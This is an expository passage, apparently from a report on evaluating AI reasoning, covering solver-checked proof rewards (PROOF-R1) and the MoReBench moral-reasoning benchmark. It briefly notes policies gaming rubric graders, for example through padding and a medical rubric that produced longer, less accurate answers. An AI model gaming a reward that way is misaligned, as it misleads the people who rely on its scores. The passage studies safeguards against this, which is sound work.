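A program can determine whether a step follows from its premises if the step is written in formal logic. A solver looks for a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and the step is valid if no such case exists. For example, suppose every manager has access to a system and Alex is not a manager. A model may conclude that Alex lacks access, but the step is invalid because the solver can find a case in which Alex has access for another reason, such as being an engineer. Unlike language-model judges, which sometimes supply a missing premise, the solver uses only the premises it is given.

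In September 2026, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, built a training method called PROOF-R1 around this test. Each step has to name the earlier statements it uses, its conclusion and the rule of logic that connects them. The reward for a step depends on how many checks it passes:

- 0 if the step is malformed
- 0.1 if it is well formed but its conclusion doesn't follow
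- 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the named rule is wrong or the step makes no real progress
- 1 if it passes every check.

In PROOF-R1, a later step can use a conclusion only after the solver has verified it. The method also traces the final answer back through the steps it depends on, and only those steps get credit or blame for the answer. An irrelevant step can still earn some credit for being valid.

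In the library problem, the solver would accept Response C's "10 + 4 = 14" as an inference and reject Response B's "40 − 8 = 30". But PROOF-R1 would not reward C's addition, because the misreading in C's first sentence would fail its own check, and every later step that relied on it would cite an unverified statement and earn at most 0.1. To score coherence alone, a developer would have to let the solver assume earlier conclusions whether or not they were true.

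Training on these checks changed the reasoning much more than the answers. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 92.6% of hard logic problems correctly after training with the full method and 90.3% after training without the step checks. With the step checks, 90.2% of its steps passed the logical and rule checks, compared with 57.7% without them. The gain partly carried over to a benchmark that needs rules of logic absent from the training problems, where the share of steps that passed rose from 38.9% before training to 59.7% after. An older Qwen model did much worse, with only 19.4% of its steps passing even after full training.

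The main limitation is that these problems come with every premise already written in formal logic, without the ambiguity and unstated background knowledge of ordinary language. For most proofs in prose, a person or program still has to translate each step into formal logic, and a solver can validate a mistranslated step that the original argument doesn't support.

### Moral reasoning

Mathematicians nearly always agree eventually about whether a proof is valid, but careful people may defend opposite conclusions about a moral dilemma, so a grader may be able to score only the quality of the reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the responses. A criterion might be that the response identifies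 a person affected by the decision or explains how it weighs two duties against each other.

Fluent but poor reasoning is a serious risk here, because no fact about the world will expose it. The benchmark has several safeguards:

- Every criterion concerns one specific point in one dilemma, so general remarks about balance earn little.
- A second expert reviews each set of criteria, which makes it harder for one person's moral views to decide the score.
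- Criteria have weights from −3 to +3, and a response loses credit for meeting a negative one, for instance by giving harmful advice.
- A second version of the score divides by the length of the reasoning, so a model can't win just by mentioning everything.

With the length correction, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. Without it, the largest model never did, apparently because smaller models wrote more and so met more criteria. The negative weights are a weaker safeguard, because fewer than one in ten criteria has one. Most criteria still reward a response for including something, as did the medical rubrics that led a policy to write longer, less accurate responses.

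The researchers also tested the criteria on arguments that experts wrote for 30 dilemmas at low, medium and high quality. The scores separated the three levels, and padding can't explain the difference because all the arguments were about 500 words long. Other experts then wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first set, so the criteria didn't noticeably favour one side. This comparison is the most useful safeguard because it checks that the score depends on the reasoning and not the verdict.

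In a smaller set of 150 dilemmas, models have to reason within a named moral theory, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism. Grading their answers is closer to judging coherence, because a grader can check whether a conclusion follows from Kant's principles without deciding whether Kant was right. Models did best with Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics and a theory that bases morality on bargaining.

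On the main benchmark, the models met about four-fifths of the criteria on avoiding harm but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations logically. Skill in mathematics and coding didn't predict the scores. The judge was imperfect, with an F1 of about 76 against expert verdicts, and *MoReBench* used it only to evaluate finished models. Before using such a rubric as a reward, a developer should ask experts to write deliberately persuasive bad arguments as well as plainly weak ones, and check the scores again as the policy trains.
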